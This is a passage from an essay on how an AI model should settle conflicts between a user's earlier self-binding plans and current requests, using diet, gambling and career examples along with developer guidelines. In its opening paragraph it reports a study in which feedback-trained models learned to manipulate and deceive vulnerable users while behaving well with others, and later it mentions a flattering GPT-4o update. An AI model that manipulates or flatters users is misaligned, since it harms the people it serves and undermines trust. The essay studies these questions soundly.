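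Experiments suggest that the incentive to manipulate is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment doesn't show how often real people would be manipulated, but it shows that good average behaviour can hide manipulation. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) raises a similar concern about groups, which may be easier for an AI system to satisfy if their members' preferences become less diverse.

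Psychological connectedness gives Bob some protection, although it made almost no difference in the fruit owner's overnight case. A believer who no longer shares the original Bob's beliefs and desires is less connected to him. Suppose we weight the believer's scores by that connectedness. Over three periods, converting Bob no longer raises the total score if the weight is below 0.65. Over twenty periods, the weight must be below about 0.16, because the believer has many more periods to enjoy.

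It may be impossible to solve the problem with a better formula. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her assistant can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's two states the same scores as Bob's, so any formula that would make the assistant nudge Diana would also make it convert Bob. Anyone who thinks the assistant should help Diana and leave Bob alone must rely on something the scores omit, such as whether the assistant misled either person. A more detailed model could include this, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could specify everything relevant in advance.

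### A craving or a change of mind

Alice's request for fast food could come from present bias or from a change in her values. If she is present-biased, she wants an exception tonight but would still choose healthy food for next week. She could have predicted this request when she gave the original instruction, and may have given the instruction because of it. If her values have changed, she no longer wants the instruction followed next week either.

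An assistant could therefore ask her about next week. Her answer would be useful but not conclusive evidence, because hungry people can misjudge what they will want later. It also wouldn't show whether the assistant had caused the change.

If Alice now cares less about her health than about enjoying her food, she and her earlier self would score the same meals differently. The long-run criterion leaves out β, but that doesn't settle whose scores to use.

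Existing methods for learning preferences don't reliably separate changes in what a person values from hunger or changes in belief. Carroll and colleagues think that hunger and changes in belief should usually not count as changes in a person's reward function, but a method that can't tell the difference will record them that way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who are discovering what they wanted all along from people whose values are changing, through drift or a deliberate decision. An assistant can aim for the preferences the first group will settle on, but there may be no such fixed target for the second. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know why preferences changed before deciding whether an AI should follow the change.

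Even when present bias is the only problem, an assistant that reconsiders its choice every day can repeat its user's mistake. Pitis describes an agent that values both work and play but discounts future play much more steeply than future work. It scores working every day at 3.00, playing today and working from tomorrow at 3.20, and playing every day at 1.00. So it plays today, faces the same choice tomorrow, and ends up playing every day. An assistant like this would order Alice's fast food every night while planning to start refusing the next day.

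Pitis proves that, in general, an objective that depends only on the present situation can't consistently combine goals with different discount rates. The objective must also depend on the past, which in Alice's case includes the fact that she has already had her exception.

An assistant could also commit to a plan more firmly than a person can, as Carroll and colleagues point out, provided the user can't switch it off. Today's tools often don't bind users that firmly. For example, *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that Apple's Screen Time lets people easily ignore the limits they set for themselves.

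### Learning the plan and limiting the influence

An assistant that serves the long-run self also has to learn what that self wants. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study this for people whose preferences reverse over time. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefit in the period after that has a reward of 30. The person divides rewards one period away by 2 and rewards two periods away by 3. At first, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

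Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about such a person's reward function to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. In the fruit tree example, an assistant that only sees the owner eat each fruit unripe can't tell whether the owner has β = 0.4 and values ripe fruit at 1, or has no present bias and values ripe fruit at 0.4. A lock would help the first owner and harm the second. The assistant could distinguish them by asking on day 0, but it would then be relying on a choice made in advance.

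*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) takes the goal as given. It models a project as a network of tasks and studies how a helper could remove distractions or add shortcuts so that a present-biased person finishes it. An assistant could use this approach to help carry out a user's plan, but someone must first decide that the plan should prevail.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, instead propose limits on how an assistant may change its user. The assistant would pursue an estimate of the user's well-being over the whole interaction, using only policies within those limits. One limit caps the total conflict over time between the user's immediate wants, goals and deeper values, and another caps how much the user would regret the outcome at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep the user's beliefs well grounded and guard against manipulation.

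The first two limits would not protect Alice, because she would feel less conflict and have no regrets if the assistant soothed her worries. The limits on manipulation and false beliefs would have to protect her, and someone would have to decide how strict to make them.

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because, they say, inaction always satisfies it. That is true only of the requirement that no self does worse than under inaction. Inaction fails the efficiency requirement whenever some policy would help one self and harm none, as the lock does over three days. Kanwal and Tran's broader criticism still seems right for an assistant that can change its users in many ways, because almost anything useful it could do would displease someone its user might become.

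## Deciding between a user's plan and a user's request

Besides using a formula, developers of AI assistants write guidelines in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. These guidelines partly determine whether a user's earlier plan or current request should prevail.

### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should respect a user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". If a user wants to fix code in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Claude should also give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules, so Claude has to work out how much weight is appropriate.

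Anthropic's guidelines for Claude come closest to addressing a conflict between selves when they discuss reliance on Claude, which they treat as acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, so Claude can simply write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills. An earlier goal can therefore change what counts as helping today, but it doesn't mean Claude should refuse to write the code.

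OpenAI rewrote its guidelines, the Model Spec, around five core values in October 2026. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*).

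*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to present bias. OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, the user might regret sending an angry email, or realise that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

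That warning is about predicted decisions, but someone who told their assistant last month to refuse all requests for fast food has made an actual decision. The outcome then depends on how the assistant handles conflicting instructions. In an earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by authority, with its own fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. The dieter's instruction and a later request for a burger both come from a user, so the assistant should follow the request. Mowshowitz compared the new edition with its predecessor and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new edition also has several pages on using a user's history, under which the history should inform the model's response but not override the details of a request.

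The same ranking gives users a way to bind themselves. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but not solutions. If a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints, because the developer outranks the student. Askell and colleagues similarly let operators, the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude, restrict what users can change. They add that the operator and the user can be the same person, and that someone's role in the conversation determines which they count as.

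A person could therefore build a simple app, write their diet into its instructions and then talk to it as a user. They could still edit the instructions, but that would slow them down. Few people build their own apps, but a company could offer everyone a similar setting.

### Ratings now and ratings later

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow the guidelines. One reason an assistant might side too readily with the present self is that developers train it partly on people's ratings, and ratings given in the moment reflect the rater's present bias (β).

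Suppose a dieter asks an assistant to order a burger instead of the salad they had planned. The burger gives them 10 more units of pleasure tonight but does 12 units of harm over the following weeks. With β = 0.75 and δ = 1, they value the burger at 10 − 0.75 × 12 = 1 when they ask for it, so they will approve if the assistant orders it, even though its value is 10 − 12 = −2 by the long-run criterion.

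OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to correct this by having people rate a conversation only after seeing a simulation of what would happen after it. In tests on assistants that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses, the method served users' real goals better than training on immediate ratings. But it mainly corrects wrong predictions, such as believing that a product has a feature it lacks, and the dieter may predict the consequences of the burger perfectly and still want it.

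Ratings made in hindsight can also be biased, because they can leave out past pleasure, just as immediate ratings underweight later harm. A few weeks later, a dieter who no longer cares about the pleasure of the burger will rate the order at −12. They would give the same rating if the burger had been part of a friend's birthday dinner and had brought 20 units of pleasure, although that evening scores 20 − 12 = 8 by the long-run criterion.

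A developer could avoid both errors by asking users about each period separately. The dieter would report 10 units of enjoyment during the meal and 12 units of harm afterwards, for a total of −2. But this total is a form of real-time reward, so it would still give the assistant an incentive to change what its users enjoy.

### How long a stated preference lasts

An assistant has less reason to follow a user's earlier plan if the user no longer holds the values behind it. *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) measured the patience of about 1,400 people over two years. Average patience did not change, and individuals' answers were fairly stable, though some changed noticeably. So a rule the user set last month probably still reflects how they value the future.

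Values can change much more over a decade, and people underestimate this. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said they had changed a lot in the past ten years but expected to change little in the next ten. Someone who gives an assistant a permanent instruction is likely to make the same mistake, which is a good reason to give such instructions an end date.

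### How institutions bind a later self

The economist Thomas Schelling collected cases in which people ask others to hold them to a decision. In one, patients at a cocaine clinic in Denver wrote letters confessing their drug use, which the clinic would send if the patient failed a random drug test. A patient who was a doctor might address the letter to their licensing board. In another, a pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she begs for it. Schelling noted that the law offers little help with such arrangements, because a person who makes a promise to themselves can also release themselves from it.

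In psychiatry, a self-binding directive is a document in which someone with an episodic illness, such as bipolar disorder, asks in advance to be treated during an episode even if they object at the time. Dutch law provides for these directives. The person must be competent when they write one and must describe the circumstances in which it applies, and a court must authorise any compulsory treatment.

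In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported having the condition, and 82% favoured the directives. Most of those in favour explained that illness distorts their thinking. That reason doesn't easily apply to a dieter, who can still understand what they are choosing during a craving.

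Gambling rules are closer to what an assistant might need. In Britain, people can exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for a fixed period, and can't cancel early. They can also limit their deposits. A lower limit takes effect immediately, but a higher one takes effect only if the customer confirms it and 24 hours have passed.

Cooling-off periods for purchases instead let a later self undo what an earlier one did. In the European Union, a person who buys something online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason.

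| Arrangement | Power it gives | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's letter | An earlier self can penalise a later one | The patient volunteers, and only a failed test triggers the penalty |
| Self-binding directive | An earlier self can authorise treatment | Competence when writing, stated circumstances, a court's approval |
| Gambling self-exclusion | An earlier self can block access | The person chooses a fixed period |
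| Deposit limit | An earlier self can slow down a later one | The person can always raise the limit by waiting a day |
| Cooling-off period | A later self can cancel a purchase | A short deadline |

Askell and colleagues propose that Claude should be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour it would normally avoid than about instructions to be more careful, an asymmetry like the one for deposit limits. They are mainly concerned with users who pretend to have more authority than they do, but the same asymmetry would suit limits that users set for themselves.

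A delay can also separate requests driven by present bias from more considered ones. Suppose a bet would give someone 30 units of excitement tonight and do 38 units of harm later. With β = 0.75, betting tonight is worth 30 − 0.75 × 38 = 1.5 to them, so they want to raise their betting limit. If the new limit can't take effect until tomorrow, they discount the excitement as well as the harm. The bet is then worth 0.75 × (30 − 38) = −6, and they have no reason to ask. Someone who would get 45 units of excitement from the bet would still ask, since 0.75 × (45 − 38) is positive.

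The test doesn't require anyone to decide which self is right, but it can fail. An excited gambler may wrongly expect to be just as excited tomorrow and ask for the higher limit anyway. Having to confirm the request the next day gives them another chance to notice the mistake.

### Should the latest request simply win?

The best argument for always following the current request is that the user usually knows more than the assistant. They may know, for example, that tonight is a friend's birthday or that their doctor has relaxed the diet. Their earlier plan may also have been poor, made in a burst of enthusiasm.

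Refusal often achieves little, because the user can open another app. They may then stop telling the assistant about their plans, which leaves it less able to help next time. Letting a company's software overrule people for their own good is also dangerous, since one mistaken policy could affect a very large number of users at once. OpenAI warns of this sort of danger when it says that a model substituting its own judgement risks "paternalism or worse".

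But an assistant that always follows the latest request always favors the present self. The dieter who said "refuse if I ask" made a request too, and an assistant that ignores it denies them a service they wanted. People can already ask a friend or a bookmaker to turn them away, and it would be odd to deny them the same help from an assistant to protect their freedom.

An assistant can also make lapses easier. If ordering a burger used to take ten minutes and now takes one sentence, some people will order burgers they would otherwise have skipped. Businesses that profit from impulses also try to reach people when temptation is strongest, so the current request may not be entirely the user's own idea.

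These arguments support letting people bind themselves if they ask to, but not letting an assistant infer a plan from someone's behaviour and enforce it uninvited. OpenAI similarly says that the assistant can help with a user's long-term goals but must not pursue them in ways that the user's instructions neither state nor imply.

### A procedure

When a user's request conflicts with their earlier plan, an assistant should first find out whether the user has learned something new. For example, if the user planned to follow a strict diet and their doctor has since relaxed it, the plan no longer has its original purpose, and the assistant should comply. The assistant can consider whether the earlier self would have allowed an exception if it had known what the user knows now.

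If nothing has changed, the assistant should consider what the user meant by the earlier statement. "I'm trying to eat better" states a goal and justifies a reminder at most. "Don't order fast food for me, even if I ask" is meant to override later requests. The assistant can best settle the details when the user gives such an instruction, since they aren't yet tempted, by asking which exceptions to allow, when the instruction should end and how the user can cancel it.

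OpenAI already requires something similar for long tasks. The assistant and the user agree on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must check with the user. The agreement has a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new one.

The assistant should then consider how old the plan is and whether the user could undo the act. An old plan deserves less weight, given what Quoidbach and colleagues found. The assistant has more reason to slow down when the act is hard to undo. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead. Mowshowitz notes that in the new edition, users can explicitly override the rule about limiting side effects.

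Finally, the assistant can try to find out whether the user's later selves would agree by asking whether the user wants the same exception next Friday. If it asked the user how they felt on the mornings after earlier exceptions, it will also have some answers from selves who lived with the consequences.

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Comply | The user has learned something relevant, the plan has expired, or an agreed exception applies |
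| Remind, then comply | The plan was only a goal, or the harm is small or easy to undo |
| Delay | The instruction was meant to bind, and waiting costs little |
| Refuse this request | The instruction was meant to bind, the harm is serious and hard to undo, and waiting would not be practical |

Even when the assistant refuses a request, it should let the user cancel the earlier instruction from the next day. Otherwise an earlier self could bind all later selves, which even the psychiatric directives don't allow.

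Refusal is last in the table because the assistant will often be wrong about why someone is asking. Suppose that of 100 people who ask for the burger, 70 have a craving and 30 have a birthday dinner. Compared with complying silently, refusing everyone gains 2 units for each of the 70 and loses 8 for each of the 30, for a total of 140 − 240 = −100. Suppose also that a reminder changes the minds of a quarter of those with a craving, but annoys all 100 people enough to lose 0.1 units each. Reminding everyone then totals 35 − 10 = +25. By the long-run criterion, reminding people is better than complying silently, and refusing is worse than both. Refusing would be better than complying silently only if more than 80 of the 100 had a craving.

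There is little evidence yet on how much an assistant's reminders help. *Bloom* (Jörke and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of an exercise app with 54 people, half of whom had a version with an AI coach. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, though those with the coach reported enjoying exercise more. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it tested a coach that encourages users, not one that refuses or delays their requests.

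### Three requests

Three weeks ago, the dieter told the assistant that they were giving up fast food. They now want a burger, and nothing suggests a special occasion. If this is a craving, the long-run criterion favours the salad by 2 units. Refusing once fails the Pareto test, because tonight's self loses 1. But if a rule also covers one later evening, tonight's self values the 2-unit gain from that evening at 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is more than it loses. The later evening's self gains too, because it avoids the harm from the first burger.

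The dieter stated a goal but did not ask the assistant to refuse orders, so the assistant should remind them of the goal and then place the order if they still want it. It could also offer a firmer rule for next week, which they can accept or decline before they are hungry.

Another user has set a monthly gambling limit and told the assistant not to raise it on the day they ask, whatever they say. They have reached the limit and want to bet on tonight's match, with the payoffs given earlier. By the long-run criterion, refusing is better by 8 units. Refusing once leaves tonight's self 1.5 units worse off, but that self values one later refusal at 0.75 × 8 = 6 units, so a standing limit easily passes the Pareto test.

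Here the assistant should refuse. The user made the rule for this situation, they can't recover the money if they lose, and the match will be over tomorrow. The assistant should still offer to record a request for a higher limit that takes effect the next day. If the user ignores the offer once the match is over, that is some evidence that they were acting on impulse.

The third user decided at 18 to become a surgeon and asked the assistant to keep them on course if they ever wavered. Now 30 and partway through their training, they want help to resign and become a teacher. Leaving would bring 10 units of relief this year. Over the rest of their career, teaching will be 20 units better for them than surgery if their values have changed permanently, but 50 units worse if they are only exhausted.

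By the long-run criterion, leaving is worth 30 in the first case and −40 in the second, so they should leave if the chance of a lasting change is above 57%. With β = 0.75, they will want to leave if it is above 52%. Present bias therefore affects the decision only when the chance is between 52% and 57%. Whether the change will last matters far more, and the assistant can't determine that from any of the standards.

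The table shows the result of applying each standard to the three requests, assuming that the first two come from present bias. The connectedness figure for the career is based on the rate of decay given earlier, with the later gain or loss spread evenly over forty years.

| Standard | Burger | Bet | Leaving surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | Refuse | Refuse | Help if a lasting change is more than 57% likely |
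| Every self must gain | Refuse only under a rule covering later evenings | Refuse only under a standing limit | Help above 71%; between 52% and 71%, neither helping nor refusing passes |
| Equal weights, past ignored | Refuse | Refuse | Help above 63% |
| Connectedness | Refuse | Refuse | Help above 46% |
| Temptation model | Refuse if the user preferred this in advance | Refuse | Help if the wish is not a passing temptation |
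| Opportunity standard | Comply | Comply | Help |

The instruction the user gave at 18 deserves little weight. They knew almost nothing about surgical training then, and they have had twelve years to change. But resigning may be hard to undo, so the assistant should look for a way to keep both careers open. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the change will last. Resigning now is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 2 units of welfare on average. If a six-month leave of absence lowers the user's welfare by 3 units but lets them find out which career they want, it is worth 0.6 × 30 − 3 = 15. The assistant should mention the old instruction once, suggest the leave, and help write the resignation letter if the user still wants to resign.
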